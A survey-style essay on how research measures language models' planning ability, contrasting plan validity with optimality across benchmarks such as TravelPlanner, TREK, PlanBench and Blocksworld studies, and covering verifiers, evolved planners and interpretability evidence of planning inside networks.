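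In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tested models on 88 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home where a character can perform 42 kinds of action. A plan is *executable* if the simulator can interpret every step and the conditions for each step hold; for example, the fridge must be open before the character takes out the milk. *Correctness* is the share of ten human judges who say the steps would complete the task. The two scores correspond to the two halves of the definition of a valid plan. A plan to wander around the house is executable but achieves nothing, while a person's written instructions may be correct but leave out steps the simulator needs.

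| Source of the plans | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, in its own words | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, translated into allowed steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

The judges approved of GPT-3's plans in their original wording more often than plans written by people, who had to use the simulator's vocabulary, which left some of their plans incomplete. But the simulator could run fewer than one in twelve of GPT-3's plans as originally worded. To translate them, the researchers replaced each step with the most similar of the 47,522 steps that the simulator allows. This lost some meaning when a single GPT-3 step combined several actions.

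Huang and colleagues also counted steps, but only to check that translation had not made plans executable by cutting them short. Although a shorter valid plan is usually better in classical planning, a very short plan here suggested that steps might be missing. For the task "Go to sleep", a smaller model produced the single step "Go to bed", and judges sometimes accepted such plans.

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used a language model to direct a real robot in an office kitchen. For each of the robot's skills, the language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step, and a second network estimates how likely the robot is to complete it from its current position. The system, called SayCan, multiplies the two probabilities, carries out the skill with the highest product and repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

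Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but the robot's chances of completing them are 0.1 and 0.9. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each step, getting 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. It picks the step with the highest product each time and never compares complete plans.

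Ahn and colleagues scored planning and execution separately. A plan succeeded if two of three judges agreed that the chosen skills suited the instruction, and an execution succeeded if two of three judges who watched the robot agreed that it had done the task. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, 84 percent of plans and 74 percent of executions succeeded. In the real kitchen the rates were 81 and 60 percent, so the change of kitchen reduced success in execution much more than in planning. If the instruction was to bring a sponge and throw away a can, the judges accepted either order, regardless of which required less driving.

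### TravelPlanner

Travel planning became a common test for language models because it involves many conditions that people understand without training. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. For each request, an *agent*, a language model that can use software tools, searches nearly four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and other items, then writes an itinerary.

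The itinerary must meet up to thirteen constraints to pass. Eight are common-sense rules that the request doesn't state, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice or not combining a flight with driving one's own car. The other five come from the request and concern the budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and means of transport.

Let nₚ be the number of constraints that apply to plan p, and mₚ the number that it satisfies. Xie and colleagues calculate two pass rates:

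- micro pass rate = Σmₚ / Σnₚ, the share of all constraints that the plans satisfy
- macro pass rate = the share of plans for which mₚ = nₚ.

They calculate both rates separately for common-sense constraints and for constraints in the request. The *final pass rate* is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint of both kinds. If ten plans each satisfy nine of their ten constraints, the micro pass rate is 90 percent, but the macro and final pass rates are zero.

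In early results, GPT-4-Turbo's plans for 180 requests satisfied 80.4 percent of the common-sense constraints when the model received all the necessary information. Only 17.2 percent of the plans satisfied all eight constraints, and the final pass rate was 4.4 percent. When the model had to search for the information itself, the final pass rate was 0.6 percent, and the other four models passed no tasks.

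The final pass rate counts all acceptable itineraries equally. If the budget is $1,000, a trip costing $990 and one costing $600 both pass, and so do a trip with a pleasant route and one with long waits at airports. In classical planning terms, the agent has to find a satisfactory plan, and the final pass rate is its coverage. The budget is fairly strict, because Xie and colleagues adjusted it to the cost of an itinerary that a graduate student made for the same request.

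Xie and colleagues described earlier tests as mostly "single-objective optimization with fixed ground truths", whereas their own agents face "various objectives, referred to as constraints". Simon had described the same change in 1955, from maximising a total to meeting a required minimum. Xie and colleagues thought the number of constraints made the task too hard for earlier planning programs, and they did not present meeting a minimum as a lower standard.

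A simple greedy search that aimed for the lowest cost satisfied all the constraints in the request for 37.8 percent of the 180 trips, compared with 22.2 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. But none of its itineraries satisfied all eight common-sense constraints, so its final pass rate was zero. A program that minimises cost and ignores the other conditions can return a cheap itinerary that nobody could use.

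Programs soon passed almost every task. Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, report that an earlier system solved 98.9 percent of the 180 validation tasks and 97.0 percent of the 1,000 test tasks. In that system, GPT-4 translated each request into formal constraints and a conventional solver found an itinerary. Their own system solved all 180 validation tasks and 99.9 percent of the test tasks without a solver, by repeatedly revising its plans after a program identified broken constraints.

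Later scores are lower because they come from other models and from systems with different kinds of help. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.6 percent on the validation tasks with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Before the model chooses, the system removes options that break the budget or another constraint. The best rival method in the comparison reached 44.4 percent. For requests with at least five constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports 36.8 percent for a team of agents and 2.1 percent for an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (November 2026), letting the system refine its itineraries raised the final pass rate from 25 to 35 percent in one experiment and from 20 to 45 percent in another. These figures compare methods and are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can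 do.

### Benchmarks that score the better trip

Other researchers brought quality back into the score. *TRIP-PAL* (2024) combined a language model with an automated planner that maximises the user's utility while satisfying the constraints. *TripScore* (2025) scores itineraries in two stages. An itinerary with a fictional hotel or a visit outside opening hours fails the first stage and gets no points for quality. The second stage scores qualities such as how crowded the days are, how close together the sights are and how well the trip suits the traveller. *TripTailor* (2025) rates how well an itinerary fits the user on a scale from one to five, where three means it reflects some preferences but misses important ones.

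*COMPASS* (2025) compared agents' itineraries with the optimal ones, which the researchers found by exhaustive search. The agents were good at satisfying constraints but much worse at maximising the user's utility, a difference the researchers call the "feasible-optimal gap". They attribute it to agents exploring too few options. Exhaustive search is possible only when there are few options, so for larger problems they suggest ranking agents against each other. Planning competitions had the same difficulty and used the best known plan as a reference.

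A single total requires someone to decide how much each preference is worth. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), in which an agent plans for several people, awards two points for satisfying a strong preference and one for satisfying a weak one, and deducts two for arranging something a traveller has firmly ruled out. The agent is told to maximise the sum. Suppose three travellers would mildly prefer a seafood restaurant and a fourth has ruled it out. Booking it scores 3 − 2 = 1, so a planner that maximises the total will book it. Simon's job seeker, who set several separate minimums, would have rejected an option that failed one of them.

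A condition can be a constraint or a preference, depending on how the user expresses it. In *Trip+* (2026), a budget cap in the request is a hard constraint, but a budget range in the traveller's profile is not. The evaluator scores preferences inferred from the profile at 0, 0.5 or 1, using rules the agent cannot see.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, turned such unstated needs into requirements. They defined 13 types of traveller, such as people with children or with a disability, and listed the facilities that each type needs. There are nine checks, and an agent solves a task only if its itinerary passes every one that applies. The best of the 15 agents they tested, which used GPT-5.6, solved 46.2 percent of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median agent solved 6.6 percent. The best agent passed each of the other kinds of check, such as those on timing and budget, at least 86.7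 percent of the time, but it met the unstated needs on 46.3 percent of the tasks that had any.

Qi and colleagues also included 267 requests that no itinerary can satisfy, for instance because there is no route or the budget is too low. An agent has to refuse these and give the right reason. TravelPlanner could not test this because every request in it has a solution. TREK still gives the same score to two itineraries that pass all its checks, even if one costs half as much.

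Separate scores for validity and quality can mislead if the quality score covers only valid plans. In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024), Anthropic's Claude scored 0.0038 for feasibility and a perfect 1 for optimality on the hardest course-planning problems. It probably produced very few feasible plans, all of them optimal. A quality ratio that counts unsolved problems as zero would have been close to zero.

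### What recent work means by "planning" and "optimal"

Many recent descriptions of planning do not mention finding the best plan. Xie and colleagues describe planning as a sequence of actions that involves breaking down tasks, searching for solutions and making final decisions. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the research into five areas: breaking down tasks, selecting among plans, using external modules, reflection and memory. *PlanGenLLMs*, a 2025 survey by Hui Wei and colleagues, keeps optimality as one of six criteria, along with completeness, executability, representation, generalisation and efficiency.

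Other work still describes planning as a search for optimal plans. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), another survey, presents automated planning as a way to generate "robust, optimal plans". This is a common description of the older field, although many planners from that field, including LAMA, never guaranteed an optimal plan. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite planning problems as optimisation problems for a solver. The solver can guarantee an optimal plan if the model has formulated the problem correctly.

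The word "optimal" does not always refer to the cost or quality of a plan. Ahn and colleagues use it for the skill that the language model considers most likely to come next. Jeong and colleagues define the best plan as the sequence of conditions most likely to lead to the goal:

(ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ)\* = arg max P(plan reaches g | s₀),

where each ŝ is a condition that the agent intends to make true, g is the goal and s₀ is the starting point. This plan is optimal in its chance of success, and it could be long or expensive. Their system does not compute the maximum either, because it simply prompts a language model to propose the conditions.

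*DeepPlanning* (2026) lists "global constrained optimization" among the skills it tests. For travel, this means that visits must not overlap, the traveller must be able to get from each place to the next, and the total cost must stay within a limit. *HGM-Dual* (2026) describes these trips as scored by 21 feasibility checks. An agent can therefore pass by satisfying the constraints, although the skill is called optimisation.

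The older planning literature contained the same mixture, as STRIPS and A\* show. Language model researchers have put more weight on validity, partly because early models so rarely achieved it. They began measuring quality separately in 2024, when most models still could not reliably produce valid plans.

### Do language models need an outside verifier?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has argued that language models cannot plan by themselves. Part of the evidence came from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which used tools from automated planning to check models' plans. Only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans could run without errors and reach their goals. In another experiment, according to the survey *LASP* (2024), models did worse when researchers obscured the names of the objects in a problem. Changing names would not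 affect a planner that works from the conditions and effects of actions. Kambhampati concluded that the models were retrieving text similar to what they had seen, and that people mistook this for planning.

Kambhampati and colleagues developed the argument in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They distinguish between knowing roughly how people do something and producing a plan that can run. They also question whether language models can check their own plans. They propose that a language model suggest a plan and outside programs test it against a correct model of the actions. If a test fails, the language model tries again.

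The tests guarantee that any plan the system accepts is valid, but not that the language model will ever suggest a valid plan. *TRIP-PAL* objects to using this arrangement for travel because the language model may never find an itinerary that meets all the constraints.

The dispute concerns validity, and neither side requires the best plan.

Lee and colleagues showed how much a verifier can help. They ran the model Gemini 1.5 Flash, along with a program that checks itineraries, on the 180 validation tasks from *TravelPlanner*.

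| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% |
| Up to 800 separate attempts, stopping at the first valid plan | 55.6% |
| Repeated revision of ten plans | 82.8% |
| Mind Evolution | 95.6% |

Up to 800 attempts at each task solved only 55.6 percent of the tasks. If every attempt had an independent 5.6 percent chance of success, 50 attempts would have solved about 94 percent, so the model must have hardly ever succeeded on many of the tasks. Lee and colleagues suspect this was because the requests do not state the common-sense constraints, and a model that starts afresh each time cannot learn them from its failures.

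Mind Evolution keeps a population of plans and favours those with the best scores. The language model acts as a critic that explains what is wrong with a plan and as an author that rewrites it or combines it with others. The process stops at the first valid plan. In a simpler version, adding written feedback from the checking program raised the success rate from 76.1 to 91.1 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, then solved the remaining tasks.

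These results support Kambhampati's claim that a verifier makes a language model far more useful. They also show that the system can find plans without a conventional planner or solver. But some of the knowledge came from the checking program, because someone had to write into it the common-sense constraints that the requests left out.

Another task was to schedule as many meetings as possible. The meetings often cannot all fit, so a checker can confirm that a schedule is valid but not that it is the best one. Mind Evolution therefore could not stop early, and Lee and colleagues let each search run to its limit. It found the best schedule in 85.0 percent of the 500 validation problems, and in 98.4 percent after the larger model had worked on the rest.

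*LASP* called the question of whether language models can plan undecided in 2024. It cites a study of six classical planning domains in which models did well after suitable training, but had trouble with unfamiliar domains and randomly named objects. Later models weakened the strongest form of Kambhampati's claim. In *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 satisfied every check on 63.2 percent of the tasks and 92.4 percent of the checks on average. GPT-5.6's score of 46.2 percent in *TREK* also required complete, valid plans, and TREK's checker scored only the finished itinerary. (Newer models have improved on formal PDDL problems too.)

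A model that produces valid plans for about half of its tasks can plan, in the sense that it sometimes finds steps that work. Its user must still check each plan to know whether it works. The case for using a verifier therefore no longer depends on the claim that language models cannot plan, and it will remain strong as long as they make serious mistakes.

### Plans inside a neural network

A neural network may also plan without writing a plan down. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" inside the network before the model had written the first word of the second line, rather than only at the end, where the rhyme was needed. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different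 line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

The researchers counted this as planning because the network represented a future word and used it to choose the words before it. The rhyme serves as a goal, and the network has to write a line that makes sense and ends with it. The researchers did not ask whether "rabbit" was the best available rhyme.

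*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the player has to think ahead. The network learned by trial and error and, unlike AlphaZero, had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

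The researchers looked for three kinds of evidence:

- They trained simple programs called probes to read concepts relevant to planning, such as the future path of a box, from the network's internal activity.
- They followed how plans formed in this activity.
- They changed the plans inside the network and confirmed that its behaviour changed as well.

The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, and it developed this ability during training at the same time as its internal plans. Its method resembled a search that explores several possibilities at once, working forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares.

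None of these tests depends on whether the network finds the shortest solution. A network that formed a clumsy plan and followed it would pass. A program that looked up perfect moves in a stored table would solve every puzzle optimally but fail the tests, because it would not form a plan or benefit from extra time.

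## Since 2022: language models on formal planning problems

When researchers state a problem in PDDL, a validator can check every action in a language model's plan, and an optimal planner can often supply a shortest plan for comparison. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses these tools to test language models. It generates random problems in Blocksworld and Logistics, a package-delivery domain, and translates them into English with fixed templates. Each prompt explains the actions and their conditions, gives a solved example and asks for a plan for a new problem. *PlanBench* then converts the model's answer back into PDDL for the validator. Some of the benchmark's prompts, which number about 26,250, replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings.

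PlanBench tests the two aims of planning separately. In the plan generation task, any valid plan counts as a success. In the cost-optimal task, the prompt includes a cost for each action, such as time or money, and an instruction to minimize the total cost. Only an optimal plan counts as a success. Six other tasks test related skills, such as checking a plan, predicting its result and replanning after an unexpected change.

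In one example of plan generation, a yellow block is on an orange one, a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 put the yellow block on the table, moved the red block to the table, and then stacked the orange block on the red one. The red block did not have to move, so the plan has six actions when four are enough. The plan passed the test with a quality ratio of 0.67, but it would have failed the cost-optimal task.

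Early models seldom produced valid plans. In the 2023 study by the same research group, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans were valid, so there were few plans whose quality anyone could compare.

Results improved with OpenAI's o1 models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) compares two of them with GPT-4 on six tasks. It scores feasibility and optimality separately for Blocksworld and Grippers, a domain in which robots carry objects. The o1 models produced optimal plans more often than GPT-4, though some of their valid plans still contained unnecessary actions.

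Language models also had trouble with problems that have no solution. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) cites a finding that o1-preview recognised only 27 percent of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. A classical planner can prove that no plan exists by exploring every reachable state, if there are few enough of them, whereas a language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

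### Valid plans: language models catch up with planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested newer models on much harder problems. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 steps. The new set includes problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Its 360 problems were newly generated, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Any valid plan counted as a success.

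Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it could not run a planner or a search program of its own. The three classical planners were LAMA and two winners from 2023, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, and each had 30 minutes per problem. The validator VAL checked all the language models' plans.

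In the first version of the study, GPT-5 solved 205 problems and LAMA solved 204. A 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more problems than any of the three planners. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the planners. The last column shows results after Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
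|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 problems comes mostly from Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, and Spanner, which involves collecting spanners and tightening nuts. Plans in both domains repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Scorpion Maidu did better than Gemini in four of the eight domains and solved almost twice as many Rovers problems. The result shows that a language model without a planner or verifier can compete with the best individual planners, which is far more than the early PlanBench results suggested. It does not show that Gemini has overtaken classical planning as a whole, because using the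 best of the three planners in each domain would have solved 253 problems. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

Scrambling the names in the problems does not affect a classical planner, but it reduced the number GPT-5 solved by about a quarter. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 successes. Corrêa and colleagues checked whether Gemini was simply recognising familiar problems despite the scrambled names. In its written reasoning, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. It solved a net seven fewer problems in each group of four domains. If its success depended mainly on recalling a known domain, it should have lost many more in the group it did not recognise.

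The comparison did not equalise computing resources. Each classical planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds. The language models need clusters of specialised chips, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, requires more than 1,000 GiB of memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners. This is a strong reason for a company with a working PDDL model to prefer a planner, even where a language model solves as many problems.

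Coverage also doesn't measure plan quality. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch, even when parts of them were already correct. If 50 blocks are already stacked correctly and one loose block must go on top, the shortest plan takes two actions. A plan that first dismantles and rebuilds the tower takes 198, but both count equally toward coverage. Corrêa and colleagues plotted the lengths of the models' plans but did not measure how far they were from the optimum. They write that classical planners "still hold a decisive advantage" in optimal planning, and that they know of no purely generative method that guarantees an optimal plan.

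### Optimal plans for towers of blocks

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems whose optimal cost they could calculate with a formula. The model returned optimal plans for many problems on which a classical optimal planner ran out of time.

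There were four families of problems, each growing steadily harder:

- **High Towers:** twelve towers contain a single goal block, and their height grows from 8 blocks to almost 1,000.
- **Harvest:** every tower has between five and eight blocks and contains one goal block. The number of towers grows from 4 to more than 200, and the planner must stack all the goal blocks in a given order.
- **Interleaved Harvest:** every tower contains two goal blocks, and the number of towers grows from 2 to 100.
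- **Grand Challenge:** the height, the number of towers and the number of goal blocks all grow together.

Let n be the number of goal blocks, and d(b) the number of blocks on top of goal block b. If each tower contains at most one goal block, and the lowest block of the new tower can stay where it is, the optimal cost is

C\* = Σ 2d(b) + 2(n − 1).

A plan must unstack every block above a goal block and put it on the table, which takes two actions per block. Every goal block except the lowest then needs two actions to join the new tower. For example, the easiest Grand Challenge problem asks for block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the optimal cost is 14 + 6 + 2 = 22. No valid plan can leave out any of these actions, so any valid plan with this cost is optimal.

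With one goal block, the formula can give only even numbers, but the optimal costs listed for High Towers are all odd. The odd costs would make sense if the goal were to end with the block in the hand, which would take one more action. The optimal planner solved only one High Towers problem, and its five-action plan matches the listed cost of 5.

The classical planners were LAMA and A\* with an admissible heuristic called LM-Cut. The detailed results give these totals:

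| Family | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro: valid | Gemini 3 Pro: optimal | LAMA: valid | LAMA: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |

A\* solved only the smallest High Towers problem, although Bohnet and colleagues write in the main text that it solved none.

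They write that language models "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision", which is more favourable to the language model than these figures are. The claim is true of the valid plans in High Towers and the Grand Challenge. In Harvest, five of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, and one of them had 456 actions where 268 were enough, an optimality gap of 70 percent. With interleaved goals, 13 of the 18 valid plans were too long, by between 20 and 46 percent.

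The main text also gives a success rate of about 58 percent for both Harvest families, but the detailed results show 14 of 43 problems solved in one (33 percent) and 18 of 50 in the other (36 percent). Across all four families, Gemini found a valid plan for 61 of 174 problems, and 43 of those plans were optimal. In one extreme failure, it returned a plan of 16 actions for a Harvest problem whose shortest plan has 1,614.

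Gemini solved all 24 problems that LAMA solved. Its plan was optimal on 17 of them, and LAMA's was optimal on 15. LAMA found shorter plans for some of the smaller interleaved problems. With eight towers, its plan had 84 actions and Gemini's had 110, and with ten towers, LAMA's had 106 and Gemini's had 132. From twelve towers on, LAMA's plans were longer, and with twenty towers, its plan had 614 actions and Gemini's had 302.

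Every valid plan in High Towers was optimal, which is unsurprising. The planner has to remove the blocks above one goal block, and a plan can only be too long if it includes moves unrelated to this. The hard part is working out from a shuffled list of facts which blocks are in the way, and then writing hundreds of actions without a mistake. Gemini did this for plans of up to 619 actions, which takes remarkable accuracy but little choice between alternatives.

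Bohnet and colleagues think the model works through such problems step by step. Summaries of its reasoning list the blocks above each goal block in order. In successful attempts, the reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the optimal plan, at about 47 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per action. A plan of 619 actions would therefore take about 29,000 tokens. Failed attempts tended to use more tokens than successful ones, as if the calculation had become too long to finish.

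The researchers also rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract network of points and arrows, to test whether the model relied on familiar ideas about blocks. In this form, Gemini solved 14 High Towers problems and 14 Grand Challenge problems, all optimally. It failed some easy problems that it had solved as Blocksworld, but solved harder ones, including one with an optimal plan of 1,284 actions. Gemini is therefore unlikely to be only repeating a memorised procedure for stacking blocks.

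### Finding an optimal plan without guaranteeing one

Gemini found optimal plans that A\* did not, but this is consistent with Corrêa and colleagues' claim that classical planners lead in optimal planning. Before it returns a plan, A\* must rule out every shorter one, which was almost all of the work in the Gripper problems. Gemini outputs one plan without doing this, and the researchers check whether it is optimal by comparing its length with the formula.

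A user without the formula could not make that comparison. A validator would have rejected Gemini's failed plans for Interleaved Harvest and accepted the other 18, but it would not have shown which five of those were optimal. In the 2008 competition, a planner lost all its points in a domain if it produced a single non-optimal plan there. Under that rule, Gemini would have scored zero for both Interleaved Harvest and Harvest.

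The problems also favoured a planner that can find a simple method. Optimal planning in Blocksworld is hard in general because of deadlocks, but in three of the four families no tower contains more than one goal block, so goal blocks are never in each other's way. Clearing each goal block and then stacking them in order is always optimal there, and a short program could do it without any search. A general-purpose planner such as A\* does not use this method and has to consider the many possible orders for clearing the towers. Gemini apparently made use of the fact that the problem splits into separate parts. When the goal blocks were interleaved and the parts depended on each other, most of its valid plans were no longer optimal.

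Time limits also mattered. Bohnet and colleagues stopped the classical planners after 60 seconds. Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes, the usual limit in competitions, and LAMA solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld problems. A short limit also leaves LAMA less time to improve its first plan. Even with more time, the optimal planner would probably have failed on most of the larger problems, because the number of possible orders grows exponentially.

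A good lower bound, such as the one the formula gives, can prove without any search that a language model's plan is optimal. Most domains have no such formula, and a plan's cost will usually be higher than any bound that is quick to compute.

### Smaller problems and other ways of asking

Valid plans can be longer than necessary even when the problems are small. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) introduced NL2Flow, a program that generates problems about combining software services. To book a trip, for instance, an agent may need to ask the user for a date before it can call a taxi service. Kang used 2,296 easy problems with two to five available services and optimal plans of at most eight steps. A classical planner found the optimal lengths.

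On problems that had a solution, the best model, Llama-3.1-405B, produced executable plans in 91 percent of cases, valid plans in 85 percent and optimal plans in 69 percent. About one valid plan in five was therefore longer than necessary, which a test of validity alone would miss, even though the shortest possible plans had no more than eight steps. Llama-3.1-405B is an older open-weight model, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

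The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Kang replaced a detailed prompt with a concise one, the share of valid plans from another model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 77 to 60 percent, and its share of optimal plans fell from 64 to 46 percent. These figures include unsolvable problems, where the correct answer is that no plan exists.

Prompts still make a large difference to newer models. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), revised in October 2026 to include GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, presented models with problems from PlanBench and two other domains in four formats. On the larger Blocksworld problems, Claude Opus 4.8 produced valid plans 90 percent of the time with either PDDL or an English prompt that had it track the state after each action. It never succeeded on them with plain English and one solved example,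 although it solved every three-block problem in that format.

All eight models averaged close to zero on the larger problems in plain English. A model that plans so well in PDDL seems unlikely to lose the ability completely in English, so the wording of the prompts or the program that reads the answers may be partly responsible. The results also exclude 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans, because the model timed out, returned nothing or gave an answer that the program could not read. Since the success rates are shares of the remaining plans, they are a poor basis for ranking the models, but they do show that a success rate can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

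Armony and colleagues measured how far an invalid plan is from a valid one. One of their measures compares each action with a correct plan, giving 1 point for the right action in the right place, 0.5 for the right action in the wrong place and smaller amounts for partial matches. The broken plan from the three-block example at the start, which tries to pick up A instead of unstacking it from B, would get 0.125 for its first action and 1 for its second, an average of 0.56, whereas a validator gives it zero. For valid plans, their overall score uses the quality ratio.

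Their results also show that a plan can obey all the rules and still fail to reach the goal. In Satellite, a domain from the planning competitions, 97 percent of GPT 6 Sol's plans could run from beginning to end, but only 39 percent reached the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal equally often, although only 74 percent of its plans could run. Across all models and domains, 58 percent of invalid plans broke a rule with their first action.

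Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues extended the quality ratio to problems that have no solution. An answer to such a problem scores 1 if it says that no plan exists and 0 otherwise. They tested four models, some of them several years old, on 50 problems in five domains. The best combination of model and prompting method found valid plans for 78 percent of the solvable problems when it had to write the whole plan at once. The models recognised unsolvable problems less than 10 percent of the time.

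The same models did worse when they could act one step at a time. An agent could look at the current state at any time, but any action whose conditions did not hold ended the attempt. The best result was 40 percent. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting step by step should be no harder, given enough steps, because an agent can read the problem, write a complete plan and then carry it out. The agents instead changed the state much more often than they looked at it, and most of their failures came from attempting an impossible action. More elaborate prompting used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, without a clear gain.

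### Language models that write planners

A language model can also write a program that solves every problem in a domain. The user pays for the model once and can then run the program on an ordinary computer. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *GenePlan* that earlier work of this kind accepted any program that produced valid plans. Their system looks for programs that produce short plans.

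GenePlan keeps a collection of planners written in Python. It repeatedly shows some of them to GPT-4o, along with their scores and error messages, and asks the model to combine their best parts into a better planner. It runs each new planner on five to ten training problems and checks the plans with a validator. The score is the average plan length, with a large penalty for each problem the planner fails. After each round, GenePlan keeps the ten planners with the lowest scores. This favors planners that produce short, valid plans, but the final program is not guaranteed to return optimal plans, or even valid ones, on new problems.

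Murray and colleagues tested the final planners on 30 new problems in each of eight domains, two of which they invented so that GPT-4o could not have seen them. They measured quality against the best plan any method found.

| Method | Average quality ratio |
|---|---|
| LAMA, 30 minutes per problem | 0.93 |
| GenePlan | 0.91 |
| A program GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 0.64 |
| A\* with LM-Cut, 30 minutes per problem | 0.42 |

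The optimal planner came last because it left many problems unsolved, including every problem in three of the domains.

Murray and colleagues measured plan quality as well as validity, and one of the invented domains, in which researchers read papers and run experiments, shows why. A program that GPT-4 wrote without evolution solved all 30 problems, but its average quality ratio was 0.06, so its plans were typically many times longer than the best known ones. GenePlan's program also solved all 30, with a ratio of 0.71. Most of the improvement came from selection. When Murray and colleagues gave every program the same score, so that GenePlan could not select the better ones, the average ratio over the eight domains fell to about 0.56.

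Generating a planner took about 11 minutes and cost $1.82 per domain on average. The finished program then needed half a second per problem. Let G be the time needed to generate the program, t the time it takes per problem and L the time LAMA takes. GenePlan saves time overall if the user has more than

G / (L − t)

problems to solve. In the invented trading domain, where LAMA was slow, two problems were enough. In a hiking domain that LAMA solved in under three seconds, it took 355.

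GenePlan has two clear weaknesses. When Murray and colleagues replaced the names in the PDDL files with generic ones such as "action1", GenePlan did not produce a working planner in any of the eight domains. It used GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better, since the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro handled scrambled names well when it wrote plans directly. The other weakness is Sokoban, for which no simple strategy works. GPT-4o tried to write a search algorithm for it, but the resulting planner solved none of the puzzles, while LAMA solved most of them.

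Training a model specifically for planning is another way to avoid the cost of a large one. PlanGPT, which resembles the early language model GPT-2, learned from 70,000 problems per domain and needs a separate version for each domain. Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, compared it with a greedy search and with A\* in seven domains. PlanGPT solved 79 percent of the problems, the greedy search 88 percent and A\* 46 percent. Their average quality ratios, summed over the seven domains, were 5.02 for PlanGPT, 5.36 for the greedy search and 3.26 for A\*. Abdelkader and colleagues concluded that PlanGPT is no better than a greedy search, but the greedy search scored higher because it solved more problems. Counting only the problems each one solved, the average ratio works out to about 0.90 for PlanGPT and 0.87 for the greedy search. In Blocksworld, where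 both solved every problem, PlanGPT's ratio was 0.97, compared with 0.60 for the greedy search.

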